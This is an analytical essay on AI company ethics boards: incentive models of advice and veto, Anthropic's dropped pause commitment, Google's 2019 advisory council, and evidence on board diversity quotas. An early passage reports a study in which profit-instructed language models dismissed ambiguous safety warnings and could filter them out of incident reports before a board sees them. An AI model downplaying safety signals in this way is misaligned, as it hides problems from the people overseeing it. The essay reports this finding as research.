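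The company's control over information may therefore be more important than its control over appointments or pay. Employees may keep quiet if they think raising a concern is useless or risky, as *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) notes. Software may also filter out bad news. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that language models instructed to pursue profit were more likely to dismiss ambiguous signs of a safety problem. If managers use such models to sort incident reports, a board might never hear of the ambiguous cases, which most need a second opinion. The experiment used a simplified company and one document at a time, and the effect did not appear when the danger was clear.

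### Advice between people who want different things

A board that does hear of a problem still has to persuade the company. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker. In their model, the adviser reveals only the range in which the truth lies, and the advice is more informative when the two have more similar preferences.

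In a standard numerical version, a product's risk can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The company wants precautions that match the risk, and the board wants precautions 10 points higher. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the difference between the precautions taken and those it wants. If the company believed the board's figures, the board would add 10 points to each one. The company expects this and discounts what the board reports. At best, the board can credibly convey only whether the risk is above or below 30. If the gap between them were 1 point, the board could distinguish seven ranges. At 25 points or more, the company would learn nothing from the board.

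*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, explains the extremes, where an adviser who wants exactly what the listener wants can reveal everything, while talk is worthless if one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Procedural standards reward independence, but independence makes an advisory board less persuasive. Members who care much more than the company does about harm to outsiders are the most likely to object, and the company has good reason to discount their objections. Members who share the company's aims are more persuasive but will object less often. A board with a veto avoids this problem because it can act on what it knows without persuading anyone.

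Evidence also makes a company more likely to follow the board. The calculation above assumes that the company cannot check what the board tells it. If the board presents test results that engineers can reproduce, the board's motives hardly matter.

Good evidence can also change the company's own estimate of *g*. Suppose the board shows that courts will probably make the company pay for 25% of the $400 million harm, not 10%. The company's share rises to $100 million and *g* falls to zero, so the company cancels the product because it would no longer be profitable. The board has prevented $400 million of harm, although it has not constrained the company by the definition used here. An advisory board may do most of its good by finding cases in which the company has misjudged its own interests.

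### When a company gains by tying its own hands

A profit-seeking company might make an ethics board's veto hard to remove partly because customers, employees and regulators may value a promise the company cannot easily break. A hospital that plans to rely on an AI system for ten years may pay more to a supplier that will find it hard to cut corners in year three. A veto that the company could cancel overnight would not give the hospital that assurance.

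Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so power given to a subordinate is only a promise not to interfere. The promise lasts as long as keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it.

Suppose customers' trust in a veto brings the company $8 million a year indefinitely, and the company discounts future income at 10% a year. The trust is worth $80 million today (8 divided by 0.10), enough to account for all of *k* in the model. But if the company expects a rival to overtake it in five years, after which the trust will earn nothing, the trust is worth only about $30 million today. The company would then override the veto for the original gain of $60 million.

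This works best when the promise protects the people who pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its improvements. People outside the market are harder to protect this way. A hospital will pay for accurate diagnoses, but it has little reason to pay extra to prevent the same model from helping a stranger break into someone else's computers.

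Anthropic's safety policy is an example of a company restricting itself and later loosening the restriction. In September 2023 the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A company can obey or remove a written policy like this, just as it can an ethics board. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it was able to do this alone. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause because it expected some of the later safeguards to be very hard, or even impossible, for one company to introduce alone.

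Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, which were the affordable part of its commitment, and gave up the expensive part, as the model predicts. The company has a partial defence, because the research organisation RAND found that no company could have met at least one of the security standards in question at the time.

Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels at which the most demanding safeguards would have applied. A promise is probably easiest to drop at that stage, because nobody can yet point to a dangerous product that it would have stopped. An evaluator who looks only for vetoes that a company has overridden would miss constraints that the company removed before they took effect.

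Williams and Freund report that the change led some people to lose trust in Anthropic's commitments. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many observers now expect the company to make some effort on safety but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the change, partly because they had already thought a pause unlikely and partly because the promise had always included an escape clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also think the promise had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. In the terms of the model, the promise had increased *c*, even for people who doubted that the company would keep it.

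### Powers that are hard to take back

Charters and contracts can give a board powers that a company cannot revoke at will. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) examines one such board, at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors would control the subsidiary's board and choose their own successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of operations and finance.

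For about 20 years, Unilever and the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's settled their disputes in private. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Lawsuits and counter-boycotts followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. During the dispute Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

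Unilever still got its way in 2022, when it gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. In 2025 it spun off its ice cream business into a separate company. It did not need to abolish the board to do either. Even if no one can dismiss a board, the parent company may still be able to sell the division it oversees. The *k* in the model is therefore the cost of the cheapest way around a veto, which may be much less than the cost of abolishing the board.

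Fried and Reiter conclude that boards of this kind can do too much as well as too little. The directors hurt Unilever's investors and got the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the failed dismissal of Altman at OpenAI, and expect few companies to choose such boards. However, they rely on only two cases, one of which concerned a foreign conflict rather than product safety. Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

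The Ben & Jerry's case supports the sceptics in one respect, since the board lost its biggest fight. But a company that considered only the costs would hardly have chosen such an expensive fight. Companies have to guess *c* and *k* before they act, and one that has watched Unilever may guess higher. The prospect of a fight that both sides would prefer to avoid can therefore give a board influence, which may partly explain why the two sides at Ben & Jerry's compromised quietly for so long. Because those disputes were private, outsiders can't tell how often Unilever gave way.

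### What competitors change

So far, the company has lost only the profit from a product it cancelled, but with competitors it may lose more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Suppose that cancelling the $100 million product would also send existing customers worth $50 million to a rival with a similar product. Then *g* rises from $60 million to $110 million, and the $80 million veto no longer holds.

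Cancelling may also do less good. If the rival's product causes most of the same harm, the board has cost its company a great deal and protected hardly anyone. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that unless strong mission boards spread across the industry, companies without them will take the opportunities that companies with them give up.

Economists have studied this as a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes several earlier models, including one by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. In a model by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies choose how fast to advance while both face the same risk of disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough, because neither company can escape the disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the two to hold back, since neither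 can be sure how far ahead the other is.

Anthropic defended its new policy with an argument about racing. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The argument is sound if the rivals are close behind, are less careful and would not slow down in response to a pause. It is also very convenient, since any company can make it about its rivals. If three companies all do so, all three will go ahead even if each would have preferred a general pause.

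Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but doubt that a pause would influence nobody. They think it would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act. Anthropic's original policy did spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and 11 other companies have done so in all. However, a company gives up much less by promising a framework than by cancelling a product, and these documents' low scores for content suggest that companies mostly adopted the parts that required little sacrifice.

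Competition can also make a board stronger. An engineer who resigns over a dangerous product can find work more easily if a rival is hiring, and a customer who objects can switch. Both possibilities increase *c*, but only if the rival is more careful, or at least seems so, and staff and customers care about the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that AI companies cooperate on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. Sharing research could make precautions cheaper, but it would not stop a rival from taking the customers of a company that cancelled a product. An enforceable agreement or law that kept every company from selling the product would prevent this. In the example, *g* would lose the extra $50 million and return to $60 million, so the board's $80 million veto would hold again.

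## Who sits on an ethics board and what variety of members can add

The arithmetic of *g*, *c* and *k* treats an ethics board as one person with one set of aims, but real boards have several members. People who want those members to be varied argue that variety helps a board notice more errors (knowledge), gives the people affected by a product a say (representation), and makes outsiders more willing to accept the board's decisions (legitimacy).

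The knowledge claim holds only if members know different things that bear on the decision, speak up, and are believed by the others. For a company that cares only about profit, what members notice matters only if it lowers *g*, as news of a likely lawsuit would.

A board member represents the people affected by a company's decisions only if she speaks for them, and it is doubtful that she does if the company chose her and they have never heard of her. The board also needs power, since a representative on an advisory board can only give advice. Even if an eight-member board can veto decisions, the other seven members can outvote a lone representative whenever they disagree with her.

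A board's legitimacy can help or harm the public. If people trust a board, a company looks worse when it ignores the board's advice. If that trust raised *c*, the cost of ignoring the board, from $20 million to $70 million, advice alone would stop a product with a gain, *g*, of $60 million. But trust can also protect a company that has changed nothing, as Bednarz and Zalnieriute argue of procedures in general. A company therefore has a reason to want a board that looks varied and seldom objects.

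### Do varied groups solve problems better?

The best-known argument that a varied membership adds knowledge is mathematical. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagined an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem. They argued that, under certain conditions, it should hire 20 at random rather than the 20 with the highest scores.

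Variety can help a group because different people get stuck in different places. This example is adapted from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). A product has four possible designs, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. Ann can turn the 25 into the 50 and the 75 into the 100, but sees no way to improve the 50. Ben can only turn the 50 into the 75. Starting from the worst design, Ann reaches 50 and stops, Ben gets to 75, and Ann finishes at 100. Two people who both thought like Ann would have stopped at 50, although Ann is a better designer than Ben. Working alone, she reaches an average of 75 points across the four starting designs, and he reaches about 69.

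Hong and Page simulated this on a larger scale. They placed 2,000 solutions on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each problem solver followed a rule made of three numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the solutions one, four and eleven places ahead, moves whenever it finds a better one, and stops when none of the three is an improvement. Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible rules, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. Over 50 trials the random teams averaged 94.5 and the best teams 92.6, although in a typical run the random solvers averaged only 85.6 working alone, compared with 87.1 for the ten best. The best solvers had similar rules and got stuck at the same points.

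The difference is about two points. Every solver in that run was competent, with scores ranging from 84.3 to 87.3, so the simulation does not support adding people who are bad at the task.

Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a large enough random group of problem solvers will beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a still larger pool. The assumptions are that no solver ever makes a solution worse, no solver always finds the best solution, at least one solver can improve on any solution that isn't the best, and a single solver is best on average.

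The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), objected that the theorem fails if two solutions can have the same value, and that once this error is corrected it is true but nearly trivial. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die 50 times almost certainly produces a group containing all six, who together always find the best solution. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 produces 50 copies of the one best solver, who sometimes fails. It is unsurprising that the first group does better, and employers don't face this choice because they can't hire copies of the same person.

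Thompson reproduced the simulation too, but attributed its result to randomness. The teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) partly defended Hong and Page. Random teams beat teams of top performers in 97.6% of their 1,000 reruns, and the researchers report that, contrary to Thompson, other diverse teams regularly beat random ones. But they deny that the losing teams consisted of experts. When solutions' values are random, a rule that does well on one problem is no more likely than any other to do well on the next, so success on one problem is luck rather than expertise. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, success on one problem carried over to others, and the teams of top performers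 usually won. Diverse teams regained the lead when solvers had a wider range of rules to draw on. A preprint of the same work, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, adds that mixed teams of experts and non-experts did particularly well when all the members searched at once instead of taking turns.

Reviewing products is probably more like the problems on which skill carries over, since someone who found a privacy fault in one app is likely to find the same fault in another. If so, the models favour experts from several fields over a random panel, but they may not support even that conclusion. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models are not reliable evidence of when. Despite such criticism, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) still presents the theorem as proof that diverse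 groups can be expected to outperform experts.

The theorem's most troublesome assumption for an ethics board, which Romaniega spells out, is that all the solvers agree on which solutions are better. Ann and Ben both prefer the 75 to the 50. But a defence contractor and a peace campaigner may not agree that a more accurate drone is an improvement, and each might undo the other's work. The theorem could apply to a factual question, such as whether a system misidentifies people with dark skin, but not to the question of what a company ought to build.

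The theorem is about what Hong and Page call functional diversity, meaning differences in how people picture a problem and try to solve it, not about race or gender. Hong and Page thought identity might influence these differences, but warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and less trust.

### What happened when engineers wrote the code

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested whether an engineer's identity affects the bias in a program. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them on a university training course and the rest freelancers, each write a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from details in a job application. Each engineer then ran the program on 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

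The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data from an unrepresentative sample of people, a common fault in real records. The second received representative data. The third received the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language guide to correcting the fault.

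Bad data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood and followed the guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs than anyone else. However, engineers from the same demographic group, especially the same gender, tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore removed more error than averaging two men's. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, presented this as a finding about individuals, although the article reported that individuals were about equally biased.

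The mix of members can matter even when each is equally accurate. If two engineers' predictions each typically miss by 10 points, the average of the two typically misses by 10 × √((1 + *r*)/2) points, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. The average misses by 9.5 points when *r* is 0.8 and 7.7 when *r* is 0.2. Averaging does not reduce an error they share, so if bad data leads both to underrate women by five points, the average does too.

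On this evidence, a board that could make a company buy better data would reduce bias more than one that changed who wrote the code. But only about 5% of the engineers, roughly 20 people, were Black or Latino, so the evidence about those groups is weak. The engineers also worked alone, while the members of a board talk to each other.

Variety among members may help most in discussion. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, review research showing that people in socially uniform groups assume the others already know what they know, keep doubts to themselves and trust one another too easily. People who look different from each other expect to disagree, so they share and check more, even when they know the same things. Such discussion can be uncomfortable and slow, which may not suit a company in a hurry. In studies of real teams, the overall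 effect of social diversity ranges from positive to slightly negative, and it tends to be better where members have more equal power.

Later researchers have studied people working together, though on small tasks. Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024), in *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, analysed 500 online conversations about a logic puzzle and found that more cognitively diverse groups solved it more successfully. Their measures of diversity included group size and the number of initial ideas, but not members' identities. *Solitary movement style predicts collective foraging* (2026) reports no credible benefit from the mix of members on spatial search tasks, but notes that intellectual problems may differ.

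*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to ethics review. The researchers asked 27 pairs of software students to rank 24 proposed features of an AI system for approving loans, of which eight were unfair, eight promoted fairness and eight were neutral. The 13 pairs with at least one LGBTQ member firmly rejected an average of 5.23 unfair features, against 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21, so the overall scores were close, at 6.92 and 6.50 out of 16. The evidence is much weaker than the title suggests. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the researchers chose sexual orientation as the basis for comparison only after the sessions, because it happened to divide the pairs about evenly.

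*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people on four AI teams, who believed that having diverse colleagues had helped them spot bias. They may be right, but the study did not compare their products with those of uniform teams. All of this research is about noticing problems, and none of it documents a company giving up profit because of what someone noticed.

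### Google's council, March to April 2019

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone images with AI. Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. The following spring it set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to help apply those principles.

Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced the council on 26 March. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, promised "diverse perspectives" on problems such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The eight members were:

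- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- De Kai, a researcher in language technology
- Joanna Bryson, an expert in psychology and AI
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, which develops autonomous systems for the defence industry
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

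They would meet four times in 2019, starting in April, and Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions.

Acquisti withdrew on 30 March, saying that this was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019) reported that 855 employees had signed it by that evening, and Common Dreams put the eventual total at nearly 2,500, plus more than 300 outsiders. Other members came under pressure to resign. Bryson stayed, and said of James that "I know worse about one of the other people". Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not "function as we wanted" in the current environment.

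The employees objected to James's public positions, citing her opposition to the Equality Act, a bill against discrimination by sex, sexual orientation and gender identity (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council*). In a letter excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*, they also argued that AI's potential harms follow historical patterns of discrimination. Some systems, for instance, misidentify transgender people. The employees wanted "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making", and Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that staff had already been asking Google to involve marginalised people. The objection to Gibbens was that her business revived the dispute over Maven.

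Google defended James on the grounds that she brought "diversity of thought", according to the letter quoted in Boing Boing (2019). The employees accused Google of weaponising the language of diversity. Each side was using an established sense of the word. *Diversity Is Diverse* distinguishes a broad meaning, which covers variety of every kind, from a narrow one, which covers demographic groups that activists think deserve special attention.

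The case for the two appointments is stronger than the employees acknowledged. Conservatives use Google's products too, and they have little reason to trust a panel that shares the politics of Google's staff. Someone who builds unmanned aircraft may know which safeguards would fail in the field. This argument from knowledge is much weaker for James, whom Google introduced as a public policy expert without mentioning any work on AI. MIT Technology Review suggested that Google may have chosen both women to appease its critics on the right, and noted that its chief executive met President Trump at about the same time. If so, Google was seeking legitimacy in Washington.

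The two sides disagreed over whether a member's view about who deserves protection adds a perspective or disqualifies the member. The answer depends on the council's job. It needs members who disagree about values if it is meant to debate contested values, but if it is meant to look for harm to transgender users, it needs members who would count it as harm. Google had asked for general advice and never made clear which job it wanted the council to do.

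The dispute over Google's council was almost entirely about its membership. In his announcement, Walker mentioned no right for the council to see unreleased products, receive a reply or stop anything. Because the council closed in the month of its first planned meeting, nobody learned how Google would have treated unwelcome advice. If Google had replaced James with a campaigner for transgender rights and Gibbens with a pacifist, the council would still have met four times a year to give advice that Google could ignore. Google's employees, who had no seats, had more effect on the company than the council did, having already caused it to lose a Pentagon contract.

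### Varied and dependent

Members can differ in identity, expertise, opinion and interest (what they, or the people they speak for, stand to gain or lose). De Souza Santos and colleagues use a common classification that divides team diversity into social, informational and value diversity, which roughly match identity, expertise and opinion. This classification leaves out interest, the kind of diversity that matters most when a product harms outsiders.

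Diversity of one kind doesn't reliably indicate diversity of another. James is a Black woman, but nobody could infer her view of the Equality Act from that. A philosopher and an economist have different expertise, but they share an interest if both hope for research grants from the same company.

Even diversity of identity can be hard to measure. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe three standards, which give different results for, say, a 20-member board in a country where a dominant group makes up 40% of the population and three others make up 20% each. Equal representation gives each group five seats. Proportional representation gives the dominant group eight and the others four each. A board meant to correct past exclusion might give ten seats to the group that has suffered most from it. If a product mainly harms that group, its members have five, four or ten votes under the three standards,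 always short of a majority. Legal quotas for company directors and the global membership of Meta's Oversight Board raise the same difficulty.

A board's independence is separate from its variety and depends on whether the company can influence members by choosing, paying, informing or dismissing them. The members of Google's council varied in expertise and opinion and had careers elsewhere. But Google picked them, gave them a one-year term and closed the council with a note at the top of the blog post that had announced it. Walker also specified that members represented only their individual perspectives.

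Critics inside a company are more exposed. Meredith Whittaker, a Google employee who had celebrated the council's end, said the company later told her she could stay only if she abandoned her work on AI ethics, according to *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation* from the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded.

Two invented boards show how far apart variety and independence can be.

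| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven people of different ethnic backgrounds, professions and politics | Seven privacy lawyers from one city |
| Who chooses them | The chief executive | Consumer groups |
| Terms | One year, renewable by the company | Five years, not renewable |
| Agenda | Whatever the company sends | Any product the board chooses |
| Likely failure | Sees the problem and keeps quiet | Speaks freely and misses problems outside privacy law |

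Board A would satisfy most diversity requirements, but the company could still fill it with people who share the company's views. Suppose 30% of the qualified candidates in every demographic group would vote against a certain profitable product. If the company can identify them, it can choose every board member from the other 70% and still meet any required demographic mix.

A rule about whose interests members represent is harder to evade, as long as the company does not choose the members. If the people harmed by a product elect their own member, the company cannot screen her out, but it can still outvote her or, if the board is only advisory, ignore her.

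## Diversity requirements for company boards and their effect on conduct

Hardly any AI ethics board has worked under a binding diversity rule, so there is almost no direct evidence of how such a rule would affect an AI company. The best substitute is evidence about boards of directors. Since 2003, several governments have required companies to include certain groups among their directors, and economists have compared the companies that had to change their boards with those that didn't.

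Directors have power that most ethics boards lack. If diversifying a company's directors barely changes its conduct, diversifying an ethics board that the company may ignore should change it even less. This inference has limits. Directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, which may lead new directors to make the same decisions as their predecessors, while members of an ethics board usually owe shareholders no such duties. Most diversity requirements for company boards also concern sex or race, whereas an ethics board might need variety in expertise or interests.

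Both sides in the debate tend to conflate who sits on a board, what the company earns and how it treats other people. A diversity requirement can easily change the board's membership without changing the company's earnings or conduct.

### Who gets a seat

Norway passed the first quota in 2003, when women held about 9% of the seats on the boards of its public limited companies. The law called for roughly 40% of each sex, but it would become compulsory only if companies failed to comply voluntarily by mid-2005. They failed, and on 1 January 2006 only 17.5% of them met the standard for directors elected by shareholders, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. The government then gave existing companies until the end of 2007 to comply or be dissolved, and they met the deadline. Norway is now extending the quota to private companies with more than 30 employees or an income above 50 million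 kroner. The law firm Thommessen estimates that this affects about 20,000 enterprises. The last of them have until June 2028, according to Hjort, another Norwegian law firm.

The broadest current rule is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2381* (2022). It gave large listed companies until 30 June 2026 to fill 40% of non-executive seats, or 33% of all directors' seats, with members of the underrepresented sex, nearly always women. Non-executive directors supervise the managers rather than run the company day to day. The directive applies only to companies registered in a member state and listed in the EU, so it does not cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's parent company, Alphabet.

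The enforceable part of the directive is procedural. A company that misses the target for women on its board must choose directors by criteria set in advance, and when two candidates are equally qualified it must prefer the woman unless there are exceptional reasons to choose the man. A rejected candidate can ask for the company's assessment, and if she shows a court facts suggesting that she was equally qualified, the company has to prove that it followed the rule. Member states must penalise companies that skip these steps. According to the preamble, however, they should not penalise a company that follows the steps and still misses the target, although national laws may be stricter.

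The company also decides what counts as qualified. If it asks for chief executive experience, few women will qualify. In a speech in June 2026, Carlien Scheele, director of the European Institute for Gender Equality, said that women held just under 10% of chief executive posts at the EU's largest listed companies. They held just under 40% of non-executive seats and less than a fifth of executive seats.

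Member states had until December 2024 to write the directive into national law. By Scheele's count, 18 had done so a year later, seven were still drafting and two had reported no measures. The European Commission's *April infringements package* (2026) gave nine states two months to act or risk being taken to court. Women's share of board seats varies widely between member states. Poland Insight's *Polish Companies Must Close Gender Gap in Boardrooms by June* reports that women held 19.9% of the seats at large Polish listed companies at the end of 2025. Martinek's *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen* (2026) reports that Austria raised its quota from 30% to 40% at the deadline, when the average there was 31.7%.

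Strict gender quotas seem to work better than lenient ones. TU Graz's *Not all countries are ready for the EU Directive*, an analysis of 2024 data, found that only countries with the most demanding quotas already met the EU's targets. Companies in those countries may also have been more willing to appoint women, but that is hard to reconcile with Norway's experience in 2006 and 2007, because the same companies ignored a voluntary target and met a compulsory one.

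Most board diversity requirements in the United States are no longer in force. California passed SB 826 in 2018, when a quarter of its public companies had no women directors, according to the California Secretary of State. The law required at least one woman on each board by the end of 2019, and three on boards of six or more by the end of 2021. AB 979, passed in 2020, also required a minimum number of directors who belonged to listed racial or ethnic minorities or identified as gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. Both laws covered public companies with headquarters in California, including Alphabet and Meta.

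State courts struck down both SB 826 and AB 979 in the spring of 2022, and a federal court ruled against AB 979 a year later. California may no longer spend money on either law. Skadden's *California Trial Court Strikes Down Women on Boards Law* (2022) notes that the state had never enforced SB 826 against anyone. Yet by 2022, according to the law firm Freshfields, 99% of the state's public companies had at least one woman director and 66% had three or more. Companies may have complied out of respect for the law, or to avoid appearing on a public list of those that hadn't. Investors were also pressing companies across the country to appoint women at the time, so these figures cannot be attributed to the law alone.

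The stock exchange Nasdaq took a milder approach. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2021, a listed company could comply either by having two diverse directors, at least one of them a woman and one from a racial minority or LGBTQ+, or by explaining why it did not. It also had to publish figures on its directors each year. On 11 December 2024, a federal appeals court overturned the approval by nine votes to eight (Cahill, *En Banc Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC’s Approval of Nasdaq Board Diversity Rules*, 2025). The majority held that the Commission could approve an exchange's rule only if the rule served a purpose listed in the securities statute. Nasdaq told companies that it would not seek further review (BCLP, *Nasdaq Concedes Invalidation of Board Diversity Rule*).

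Women's share of new board appointments at the roughly 3,000 companies in a broad American share index fell from 41.0% in 2022 to 22.7% in the year to June 2026. These figures come from *2026 State of Board Leadership* (2026) by 5050WOB, a group that campaigns for more women directors. Women's share of all board seats fell from 30.1% to 29.2%, the first annual fall in more than a decade. The rules may have kept women's share higher, but the political mood also changed in those years, and the fall in appointments began before the Nasdaq ruling.

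### What the companies earned

Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, studied 248 listed Norwegian companies from 2001 to 2009. Companies that began with no women directors had to change more than those that already had some, so the study could estimate the quota's effect by comparing the two groups. When a minister announced the plan in February 2002, shares in companies with no women directors fell by about 3.5% relative to their industries, while shares in the others hardly moved.

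Ahern and Dittmar then measured the quota's effect on Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Q fell by 12.4% for every ten percentage points that the quota added to women's share of board seats. They attributed the loss to the new directors' youth and lack of experience in top jobs, not to their sex. At that rate, a company going from no women to 40% would lose about half its Q, which seems far too large an effect for replacing a few part-time directors.

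Espen Eckbo, Knut Nygaard and Karin Thorburn (2022) reassessed these results in *Valuation Effects of Norway's Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*. Shares in one small country tend to rise and fall together, so 100 companies falling on the same day are much weaker evidence than 100 independent falls. Once Eckbo and colleagues allowed for this, the reaction to the announcement was no longer statistically significant. They also found no reliable effect on the companies' value in later years. A modest loss or gain is still possible, because a method that properly reflects the uncertainty could miss it.

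The claim about inexperience is also open to dispute. *Breaking the Glass Ceiling?* (Bertrand et al., 2019) found that the women who joined Norwegian boards after the reform were better qualified, by measures such as education and earnings, than the women who had served before it. Both findings can be true, since someone can have an excellent degree and a high salary without having run a company.

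Research outside Norway also gives little support to confident claims about how women directors affect profit. In *Women on Boards and Firm Financial Performance*, Corinne Post and Kris Byron (2015) combined 140 studies and found a correlation of about 0.05 between women directors and accounting returns, which accounts for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in returns between companies. The correlation with stock market performance was close to zero.

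### How the companies treated their workers

A company can change how it treats people without any change in its share price. *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2013) compares Norwegian companies subject to the quota with unlisted Norwegian companies and with companies in other Nordic countries. After the quota, the affected companies made fewer layoffs than the comparison group, and their labour costs rose and short-term profits fell. The effect was strongest where there had been no women directors before. It appeared even where board members were older and more experienced after the change, so inexperience does not explain it.

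This is the best evidence that a diversity rule has constrained companies, because they seem to have given up profit they would otherwise have taken. But it comes from a single reform in one small country, and the comparison includes the 2008 financial crisis, which may have affected listed companies differently from unlisted ones. Keeping workers through a slump can also increase profits later. The effect may not extend to people outside the company, since directors hear about employees constantly and may meet them, but are unlikely to know someone who is arrested because of a faulty face recognition system.

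Germany offers a test of something closer to representation, because workers there elect some directors themselves. Until 1994, German stock corporations, including small ones, generally had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for workers' representatives. The supervisory board appoints and oversees the managers. A reform then exempted corporations with fewer than 500 employees if they were incorporated after 10 August 1994, while most older corporations of that size had to keep the seats. Small companies incorporated shortly before and after that date could therefore be alike except in whether workers' representatives sat on the board.

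Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021) used this accident of timing in *Labor in the Boardroom*. They found no effect on wages, which should have been higher in the older companies if a third of the directors could shift a company towards the people who elected them. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, more capital, although opponents had predicted that owners would stop investing for fear that workers would claim the returns. These companies also outsourced less of their production, and there was no clear effect on profits.

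These workers had about as strong a position as an AI company could give outsiders. The company did not choose them, they knew the business well, and they could vote on a body with the power to replace the managers. They may have influenced investment and outsourcing, where the two sides could agree, but they did not get the company to pay its workers more.

### Environmental and social records

Pollution is similar to the external harm that ethics boards are supposed to prevent. *Women on Boards of Directors and Corporate Social Performance* (Byron and Post, 2016) combined 87 samples and found that companies with more women directors tended to have better social and environmental records. *Board Characteristics and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Endrikat et al., 2021) also found a positive association, and reported that board committees on corporate social responsibility partly accounted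 for it.

Women directors may not have caused these associations. Suppose 50 careful companies each have three women directors and a score of 60, and 50 careless ones each have one woman director and a score of 40. The number of women directors and the score would be perfectly correlated, but if the careful companies were already careful when they appointed the women, adding two women to a careless company's board might not raise its score. Women may also prefer to join companies with good records (reverse causation), and big companies tend to have both more women directors and more staff to write sustainability reports.

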